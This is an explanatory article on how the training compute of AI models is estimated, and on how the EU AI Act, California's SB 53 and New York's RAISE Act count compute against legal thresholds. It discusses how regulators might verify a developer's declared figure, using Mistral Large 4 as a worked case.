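When a developer also releases the base model, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3-Base for R1, an outsider can subtract its weights from the final ones. The difference confirms that post-training took place and shows which tensors changed and by how much, but it is poor evidence of how much compute post-training used.

Generating and scoring attempts during reinforcement learning uses compute but doesn't change the weights, and discarded attempts are never used in an update. Weights can also move in one direction and later move back, so the distance between two checkpoints can be much shorter than the path the weights took between them.

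How far the weights move depends heavily on the learning rate, which roughly limits how far a parameter can move in one step with the usual optimizers. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on example answers, it started with a learning rate of 5 × 10^-5. In the 32-billion-parameter RL run, it used 2 × 10^-6, so each step could move a parameter only one twenty-fifth as far. Yet with attempts averaging 7,000 tokens, an RL step would take about seven times as much compute per active parameter as a fine-tuning step. The models differ, but the comparison shows how fine-tuning could account for most of the visible change in the weights, and RL for very little, even if RL used much more compute.

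Cursor has published a measurement of how small these changes are at each step. After every step of Composer 2's training, it sent only the differences in the weights to the chips that generated attempts. For a model with a trillion parameters, one step's differences compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", well under 1 percent of the model's size at one byte per parameter. Rounding can also hide changes. If a release stores its weights in 8 bits, as DeepSeek-V3's mostly does, a change smaller than the gap between neighbouring 8-bit values may not appear at all.

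An outsider who knew the learning rate could estimate a minimum number of steps. A parameter that moved by 0.001 at 2 × 10^-6 per step needed at least about 500 steps. But the outsider still wouldn't know how many attempts each step used or how long those attempts were.

Estimates from weights are further limited because some RL compute affects a released model only indirectly. DeepSeek started R1 from V3-Base rather than R1-Zero, so the 101,000 GPU-hours spent on R1-Zero, more than two thirds of R1's published total, could affect R1 only through training data and what DeepSeek learned from the experiment. Similarly, the RL training of V3.2's specialist models affected the final model through the text they generated.

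A developer could narrow the uncertainty by releasing a checkpoint saved between fine-tuning and RL. Subtracting it from the final weights would isolate the change due to RL, but the developer would still have to report the number of attempts behind that change.

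## What the law counts as training compute

A model's total training compute can be many times larger if it includes reinforcement learning, synthetic text, teacher models and failed runs. What counts matters legally in the EU, where Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. An explanatory recital in the Act's preamble says this total covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". It doesn't mention teacher models or abandoned experiments.

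The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover most of what the AI Act leaves unspecified. They aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Thresholds, notification and rebuttal

The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than this to train and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, but they can cover a smaller model with unusually broad abilities. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final guidelines, reports that the draft proposed 10^22. The Commission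 explains that its earlier examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits training models for research only.

Providers of all general-purpose models have some duties, and providers of models above 10^25 must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities includes the computational resources used. Providers who release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence are exempt from keeping that documentation unless the model has systemic risk, so EU law doesn't require many open-weight developers below 10^25 to keep a record of their compute for the authorities.

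A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations or learning that a model will pass that threshold. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it. Providers must reserve chips for large runs in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model.

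The provider can argue in the notification that its model doesn't belong among the most advanced despite the compute. The provider has the burden of proof, and its evidence should include actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures aren't a valid argument, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the argument, and it can reverse that decision if the facts change. "Most advanced" has no fixed meaning, so a provider whose model is slightly above 10^25 FLOP should find this argument easier to make as the largest models grow.

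The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### What goes into the total

Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters. If a provider generates training text that isn't public, the forward passes that produced it count, including those for text the provider later discarded. If a provider builds on existing weights, by merging models or starting from one, the compute that trained those weights counts too.

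The provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluating the model and testing it for dangerous behaviour
- experiments that help only through what the developers learn from them, including failed attempts at synthetic data
- training a teacher model used in distillation
- training reward models and other auxiliary models
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

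These rules are narrower than the ones Casper and colleagues propose, which would include teachers and experiments. In the earlier worked example, a student with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion of the 4 trillion tokens its teacher generated. Training the student took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and generating the 4 trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23, so the cumulative total is about 8.5 × 10^23. The 9 × 10^24 FLOP spent on training the teacher does not count. If the developer published all 4 trillion tokens, the generation would not count either, and the total would fall to 4.8 × 10^22 for the same weights. The Commission excludes public synthetic text because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

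The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. The cumulative total is used to decide whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do. For any other purpose, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. On a natural reading, the student's figure for the 10^23 criterion is therefore 4.8 × 10^22, which is too low for a general-purpose model, even though its cumulative total is far above 10^23.

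The annex on training compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. A model's own attempts are private text generated for training, so the rule on synthetic data seems to cover them, including the discarded ones. In the earlier hypothetical run, the cumulative total would include the full 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Counting only the updates would give 1.5 × 10^24. The annex excludes the compute used to train a grader but doesn't address the compute used to run one.

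### The two methods and the permitted error

Providers may estimate training compute with either method described earlier, using chip time and utilization (the hardware-based approach) or counting operations (the architecture-based approach). For some dense language models, the Commission accepts 6ND, though it writes P instead of N for the number of parameters. Every operation counts equally, regardless of precision. Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could mean an actual value from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. They must document their assumptions.

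The Commission illustrates the methods with eight unnamed models of roughly 1 billion parameters. One has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. The Commission multiplies tokens by epochs to get about 10 trillion, which gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The token count D therefore includes repeated tokens. Counting only unique tokens would give about 10^21 FLOP.

Size is a poor guide to legal status, as another pair of examples shows. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the general-purpose criterion, while training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

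One of the hardware-based examples looks doubtful. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilization of 50 percent. That model would have processed about 108 trillion tokens by the 6ND formula, three times as many as Qwen3-8B did. Probably either the hours included other work or the chips ran far below half their peak speed.

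The annex also has a flawed test for when 6ND is safe to use. A footnote requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is supposed to make the comparisons between tokens negligible. On sequences of 131,072 tokens, Llama 3 70B has several million times as many parameters as that threshold, yet the earlier count showed that the comparisons take more operations than all its matrices. The error has little effect at the shorter lengths typical of pretraining.

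The Commission's version of 6ND uses all the parameters and applies only to dense models, so a provider that chooses the architecture-based approach for a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations in each pass.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 therefore adds to V3's total. Even if all of R1's 147,000 GPU-hours count, at a third of peak speed they add less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total stays below 5 × 10^24.

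A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Its duties to document the model, respect copyright and summarize the training data then cover only the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model has it too. The Commission justifies the relative threshold by noting that the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. It also says few modifications currently reach that threshold.

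Cursor's Composer 2 may be one of them. Its base model is Kimi K2.5, and a third of that model's training compute is about 10^24 FLOP by the earlier estimate. Cursor's own training compute would be almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would make Cursor the provider. The total with the inherited compute would also be above the systemic-risk threshold, although the section on modifiers explicitly covers only the case in which the original model already had systemic risk. Cursor could still argue that a coding model handles too narrow a range of tasks to be general-purpose.

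If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. A missing token count can therefore change a company's legal position. Alibaba didn't publish one for Qwen3.8-27B. If all 27 billion parameters are active and the model processed 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did, its pretraining took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the limit is about 1.9 × 10^24. A company that can't estimate the token count faces a limit of 3.3 × 10^22, nearly 60 times lower. Fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP would make the company a provider under the lower limit but not the higher one. The guidelines don't specify whether a company can base its estimate on an older model's token count.

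### A distilled student of DeepSeek-R1

The table applies the Commission's cumulative count to the 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which started from Llama weights. It uses the same assumptions about R1's samples as before.

| Compute | Include? | FLOP | Input from released weights | Input from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Llama | yes | 7.2 × 10^23 | 8 billion parameters | Meta's 15 trillion tokens |
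| Training the student on R1's samples | yes | 2 × 10^20 | 8 billion parameters | number and length of samples |
| R1 writing the samples DeepSeek kept | yes, unless they are public | 3 × 10^20 | R1's 37 billion active parameters | number and length of samples |
| R1 writing samples DeepSeek discarded | yes, unless they are public | unknown | R1's 37 billion active parameters | number and length of discarded samples |
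| Training R1 | no | about 3.4 × 10^24 | R1's 37 billion active parameters | DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens and GPU-hours |

The total is about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost all of it calculated from Meta's token count. DeepSeek would have had to discard more than 20 times as much of R1's text as it kept to raise the total by 1 percent. An outsider who didn't know that the student started from Llama, and counted only its training on R1's samples, would underestimate the total by a factor of about 3,600.

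DeepSeek's contribution is far below a third of Llama's compute, so the one-third rule doesn't make it the provider of a new general-purpose model.

Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, concludes from the guidelines that the compute count for a distilled model must take into account the compute used to create the original. That contradicts the annex, which leaves out the teacher's training. The broad definition of a model might explain this reading, because a company's later work on its own model belongs to that model. The Commission also names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. But a student that starts from random weights has a large pretraining run of its own, so it is hard to see how it could be a later stage of its teacher. The distillation loophole described earlier depends on this kind of student.

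Llama 4 Maverick is a harder case, because its teacher, Behemoth, was still in training when it supplied the output probabilities. If Maverick processed 30 trillion tokens, Behemoth's forward passes over them took 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, against about 3 × 10^24 for Maverick's own training. The annex excludes the compute for training a teacher but includes the compute for generating private training data, and these passes did both. Maverick's total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP if they count as generating its training data, and well below 10^25 if they count only as training Behemoth. Meta also ran separate Behemoth passes for new data, which would put Maverick over the threshold even without the shared passes if they covered more than about 12 trillion tokens. Outsiders can work out the compute for each pass from Behemoth's declared size, but they can't tell from Maverick's weights how many separate passes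 Meta ran.

### The Joint Research Centre's study

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published advice on these questions from outside experts, whose views don't represent the Commission's position. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) calls compute the best available indicator of capability before a model's release, but describes several ways in which it is becoming a worse indicator.

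Post-training can improve a model a lot with very little compute. Specialized fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of the model's original training compute. Preference training raised the 405-billion-parameter Tülu model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2, using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than its pretraining. Neither step adds much to a cumulative compute total. As methods become more efficient, the models that reach a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Any precise definition also gives developers an incentive to choose designs that comply with its wording but avoid its purpose.

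Erben and colleagues propose counting compute that updates the final model's parameters, or that creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took only 10^11, so leaving out the games would omit nearly all of the compute. Compute used to generate a language model's attempts during reinforcement learning would also count, because those attempts are training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

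Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic text. They argue that any developer can reuse such text to train a different model, as with text written by people, and that an auditor can rarely tell whether a dataset contains it or which model generated it. They acknowledge that the Act's recital names synthetic data generation, which supports counting it. The Commission followed the recital. For the 8-billion-parameter student above, the Commission's total is about 18 times theirs.

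| Compute | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic text | include | exclude |
| A teacher's passes to supply output probabilities | not addressed | include |
| Training the teacher | exclude | exclude, unless the two models train each other |
| Several trained models combined into one mixture of experts | include all | include only the largest |
| Minor techniques | include | no detailed tracking if together under 20 percent |

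The second row fits their own test poorly, because a finished teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, and a developer could reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary. The fourth row could matter more. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each and combined into one would count as 10^26 under the Commission's rule and as 10^25 under theirs. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide compute this way, but say there is no evidence yet of anyone doing so.

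They also recommend reporting both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and using their geometric mean, whereas the Commission lets the provider choose one. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's 30 percent margin.

They mainly recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 covers older models that probably don't pose systemic risks and regulators can examine only a limited number. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year.

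The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, but 10^25 and 10^23 both appear to have still applied in early December 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describe changes such as later dates for high-risk systems and new prohibitions, but neither mentions the compute thresholds. Mondaq dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, which looks like a mistake because the Commission's document is dated 2025.

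### California and New York

Two American states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, the level Erben and colleagues recommend for Europe. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The European annex includes reinforcement learning only by implication. SB 53's definition doesn't list generating synthetic data or training a teacher model.

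Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A dense model of that size would have to process about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

New York's RAISE Act took a different approach to distillation in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them using more than $5 million of compute. A distilled model could therefore be covered without anyone adding its teacher's compute to its own. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the final statute may differ on these points.

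### The public summary of training content

The EU also requires providers of all general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The Commission released its template for the summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary.

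A published summary would still be of little use for estimating D. For text, the template has three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, and corpora of 11 trillion and 40 trillion tokens both fall in the top one. The bands also describe only the size of the data, so a developer would tick the same box whether it trained on its corpus once or four times.

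## Verifying a declared figure near a legal threshold

A law that attaches duties to a compute figure needs somebody who can check the figure. For a weights-only release, there is an argument that nobody can:

1. In the EU, the duties for systemic-risk models begin when cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.
2. That total depends on the number of tokens processed and on compute that barely touches the weights, such as discarded reinforcement learning attempts.
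3. The released weights don't determine either quantity.
4. Nobody outside the company has better evidence than the weights.

If all of this is true, a model's legal status depends on its developer's word.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold does not by itself settle whether a model is classified as having systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The threshold mainly determines whether the provider has to contest the classification or the Commission has to initiate it.

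The weights also leave less uncertainty about some models than about others. Dividing 10^25 by six times the active parameter count gives the number of tokens at which pretraining alone reaches the threshold. The table does this for seven open models, using the active parameter counts in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* and the later count from the model card for Mistral Large 4.

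| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 | 16 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 | 104 |

Most published token counts for large open models since 2024 are between 15 and 17 trillion, and Alibaba's 36 trillion for Qwen3 is among the highest. To reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have needed almost three times as many tokens as Qwen3, so its pretraining almost certainly stayed below it. A dense model with 405 billion parameters passes the threshold after only 4 trillion tokens. The weights alone are inconclusive mainly for models with about 46 to 113 billion active parameters, which reach the threshold somewhere between 15 and 36 trillion tokens.

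### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is in that range. The French company Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters and 128 experts, and each token uses four of them plus a shared one. Reports on the preview gave 49 billion active parameters, and at that size training would reach 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens. The model card gives about 52 billion, which lowers the token count to 32 trillion. With either figure, training on the same number of tokens as Qwen3 would have taken slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, and training on 15 trillion would have taken less than half of that.

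Mistral has described the hardware it used to train Mistral Large 4 but not how many tokens it trained on. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company trained the model from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives 3,800. Mistral's scientists told Journal du Net, in *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, that they had used much less distillation than their competitors and owed the model's progress mostly to reinforcement learning. None of these accounts includes a FLOP figure either.

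The run's compute can be roughly estimated from its hardware. Nvidia lists a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for each of these chips, so 4,000 of them running for 60 days could perform at most 5.2 × 10^25 operations. The table shows how many operations the run would have performed at different levels of utilization, and how many pretraining tokens those would correspond to.

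| Average utilization over 60 days | Compute (FLOP) | Equivalent pretraining tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.2 × 10^24 | 17 |
| 20 percent | 1.0 × 10^25 | 33 |
| One third | 1.7 × 10^25 | 55 |
| Half | 2.6 × 10^25 | 83 |

The run would pass the 10^25 threshold if the cluster averaged about 19 percent of peak. DeepSeek-V3 reached 35 percent by the same measure, so Large 4 is probably above the threshold if Mistral spent the full two months pretraining on the whole cluster. But the two months may have included reinforcement learning, which uses chips far less efficiently, or time spent on restarts and other experiments. A normal run of 17 trillion tokens would fit the reported hardware if pretraining took only about 17 days at one third of peak.

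Lautier reports that reinforcement learning continued for three more weeks after the preview, during which the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 28 to 41 percent. If the same chips ran at 5 percent of peak, those weeks added about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. At one third of peak, they would have added 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which could by itself move the model across the threshold.

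The Commission permits an error of 30 percent, which makes the result even less certain. A provider could declare any figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and comply with the guidelines even if the true compute were on the other side of 10^25. For Large 4, that range corresponds to 25 to 46 trillion tokens.

Mistral may have given the Commission an exact figure, but according to news.at, its public documents don't state how it classifies Large 4. A Mistral governance page lists the predecessor, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, according to *La start-up française Mistral AI dévoile un aperçu de Mistral Large 4* (2026), so it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

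The public summary of training content would not help much either. AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries by 2 December 2026 and listed another 46 models whose summaries it could not find. Large 4 was on neither list. For Ministral 3 8B, an earlier and much smaller model, Mistral (2026) ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens. A summary for Large 4 with the same box ticked would fit every row of the table above. The Ministral summary does name a parent model, Mistral Small 3.1, and an outsider would need that information to count inherited compute.

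Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's general policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Mistral therefore seems unlikely to publish a token count voluntarily.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can ask for the training records, so the weakest part of the argument is the claim that nobody outside the company has better evidence than the weights. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

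Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to supply its documentation and any further information needed to show compliance. If the answer is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Each request must warn the provider of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq. Refusing to answer can also lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

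For Large 4, the Commission could ask for the batch size and number of steps, records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the number of tokens the model generated during reinforcement learning. Mistral probably has to keep documentation of its compute even if the model is below 10^25, because the exemption for open models covers only free and open-source licences, and Large 4's licence requires anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to buy a commercial one.

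These records still come from the developer, but falsifying them is much riskier than issuing a vague press release. The company would have to make the token counts, chip records and electricity use agree, and many employees would know the real figures.

The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent requests about missing training summaries and others about safety and security. It didn't name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named two. None of these accounts mentions a request to substantiate a compute figure, so the Commission's power to check one appears to be untested.

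The Commission has limited staff to check declared figures. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organization that campaigned for early enforcement, recommends that the Office focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

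### Chip and cloud records

Other companies hold some of the evidence about a training run. If the developer rents chips, the cloud provider has billing records. If it buys them, the seller has invoices and the utility has an electricity account. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) count the possibility of external verification among the main advantages of regulating by compute.

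Such records are most useful for showing that a small developer stayed below a threshold. Suppose a company had access to 500 Blackwell chips for two months. Even at half of peak speed, the chips would have performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company could not have passed 10^25 FLOP in that time.

The same reasoning can't rule out that Mistral passed the threshold, because 4,000 chips running at half of peak speed would do so in about 23 days. Mistral also trained the model in its own data centre, so no cloud provider has an independent record of the hours. The purchase records and the reported power draw of about 10 megawatts could confirm the size of the cluster, but an inspector would need Mistral's own job records to learn how much of the cluster's time went to Large 4.

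### Testing the model instead

A regulator that can't determine a model's training compute can test what the model does instead. This is easiest with an open-weight model, because the regulator can run it without the developer's permission and no one can swap in a different version for the test. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for advanced models, according to etailment.

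When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, the Act requires it to consider criteria that include parameter count, input and output types, benchmark results, number of users, training compute and dataset size. An outsider can check the first three from the released files, so the Commission could designate an open-weight model without resolving the dispute over its tokens.

The results for Large 4 are mixed. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reported by Tom's Hardware, the preview scored 38 on a general index, behind at least five Chinese open models. It also solved 82 percent of the tasks in a test of end-to-end cyberattack skills, the highest score of any model, according to Mistral. GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 percent on that test, but they declined some tasks, so their scores are a poor measure of what they could do. On another cyber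 test, Large 4 scored 16 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percent.

A provider can estimate compute before training starts, but capability tests require a finished model, and by then anyone may have downloaded the weights. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only after further fine-tuning or with better tools. A high score might lead the Commission to designate a model, but it wouldn't show that the developer had declared its compute correctly.

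### Proofs of training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for an inspector to check a developer's record of training without having to trust the developer. The firmware on each AI chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of every large training run. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could train on unrecorded chips. An inspector could then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each logged fingerprint with a declared run.

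The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number that software computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can publish a hash to commit to a dataset or checkpoint on a given date without revealing its contents.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an inspector could check a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The inspector can load one checkpoint, train it on the batches listed next, and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. The test needs a tolerance because chips add numbers in slightly different orders, which makes an exact match unlikely.

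They also describe a test that takes less computation because it needs only forward passes. A model temporarily memorizes some of the text it has just seen, so its loss on a batch should be unusually low soon after training on it. If the transcript lists text as used just before a checkpoint, but that checkpoint's loss on the text isn't unusually low, the developer probably didn't use the text at that point. As a third measure, the developer commits to the random seed in advance, so that it can't present a partly trained model as the random starting point.

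As a purely hypothetical example, suppose Mistral had processed 40 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP) but declared 30 trillion (9.4 × 10^24 FLOP), and its transcript had 100 checkpoints, supposedly 0.3 trillion tokens apart. If the missing tokens were spread evenly, the checkpoints would actually be 0.4 trillion tokens apart, and retraining any one segment should reveal the difference. Retraining it would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or seven hours on a cluster like Mistral's at 35 percent of peak.

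A cleverer developer would hide all 10 trillion tokens in a single segment between checkpoints. An inspector who retrained 20 segments at random would use a fifth of the declared compute and have only a 20 percent chance of picking the right one. Measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints first would take much less compute and would probably expose an unusually large jump.

The developer has to prepare for all this before training. For Large 4, a full checkpoint with 32-bit weights and the usual two optimizer averages would take about 13 terabytes, and 100 of them would take 1.3 petabytes. Storing them is a modest expense for a company with a cluster of this size. Disclosure is harder because the inspector has to see the training data and code, which most developers treat as trade secrets.

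A weights-only release can't supply the proof later, because an outsider has only the last checkpoint and therefore no segment to retrain. If the developer kept its records, it could show them to an inspector, and they would be better evidence than a number alone. But without hashes from the time of training, the inspector couldn't be sure that the developer hadn't assembled the records afterwards. That worry is realistic, because researchers broke an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, by forging records with less compute than training would take.

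Even a perfect transcript of the final run would cover only part of the compute that the law counts, because no checkpoint depends on the synthetic text and reinforcement learning attempts that the developer discarded. Shavit's chip logs could help by showing that the chips had been used for something the developer hadn't declared, but they require changes to chip firmware, and they wouldn't help reconstruct runs on chips without them.

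### The dispute over compute thresholds

Verifying a declared compute figure is worthwhile only if the figure matters. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds as governments have implemented them are short-sighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and extra computation at inference can all make a model more capable without a matching increase in pretraining compute. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If governments do use compute, she recommends thresholds that move with the distribution of released models, combined with other measures of risk.

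Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend it as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, but argue that it shouldn't by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. Compute is measurable, correlates with capability, and can be estimated before a model exists. Alternatives such as benchmark scores or numbers of users are available only later. They therefore disagree with Hooker largely about how much a regulator should rely on compute, and how well a fixed threshold will work as methods improve.

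The open models of 2026 give Hooker some support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 39 on the index and the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38, although pretraining Flash would take less than a third as much compute for the same number of tokens. Compute doesn't rank models reliably around the threshold, but it does better over a wider range. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are accurate enough to distinguish 10^23 FLOP from 10^25, but not 8 × 10^24 from 1.2 × 10^25.

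If the threshold is only a filter, a 20 percent error in a declared figure near it does limited harm, because the Commission can still exempt or designate individual models. Figures that can't be verified are a bigger problem if a regulator treats every model below the threshold as safe.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast, with 90 percent intervals, that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. The 10^25 forecast amounts to between almost three and eight models for each current member of the AI Office's safety team.

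Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think regulators should aim to cover. But the rule would be harder to verify, because a regulator would have to know the compute of the largest run in the world, and the company that trained the model might publish neither the figure nor the weights.
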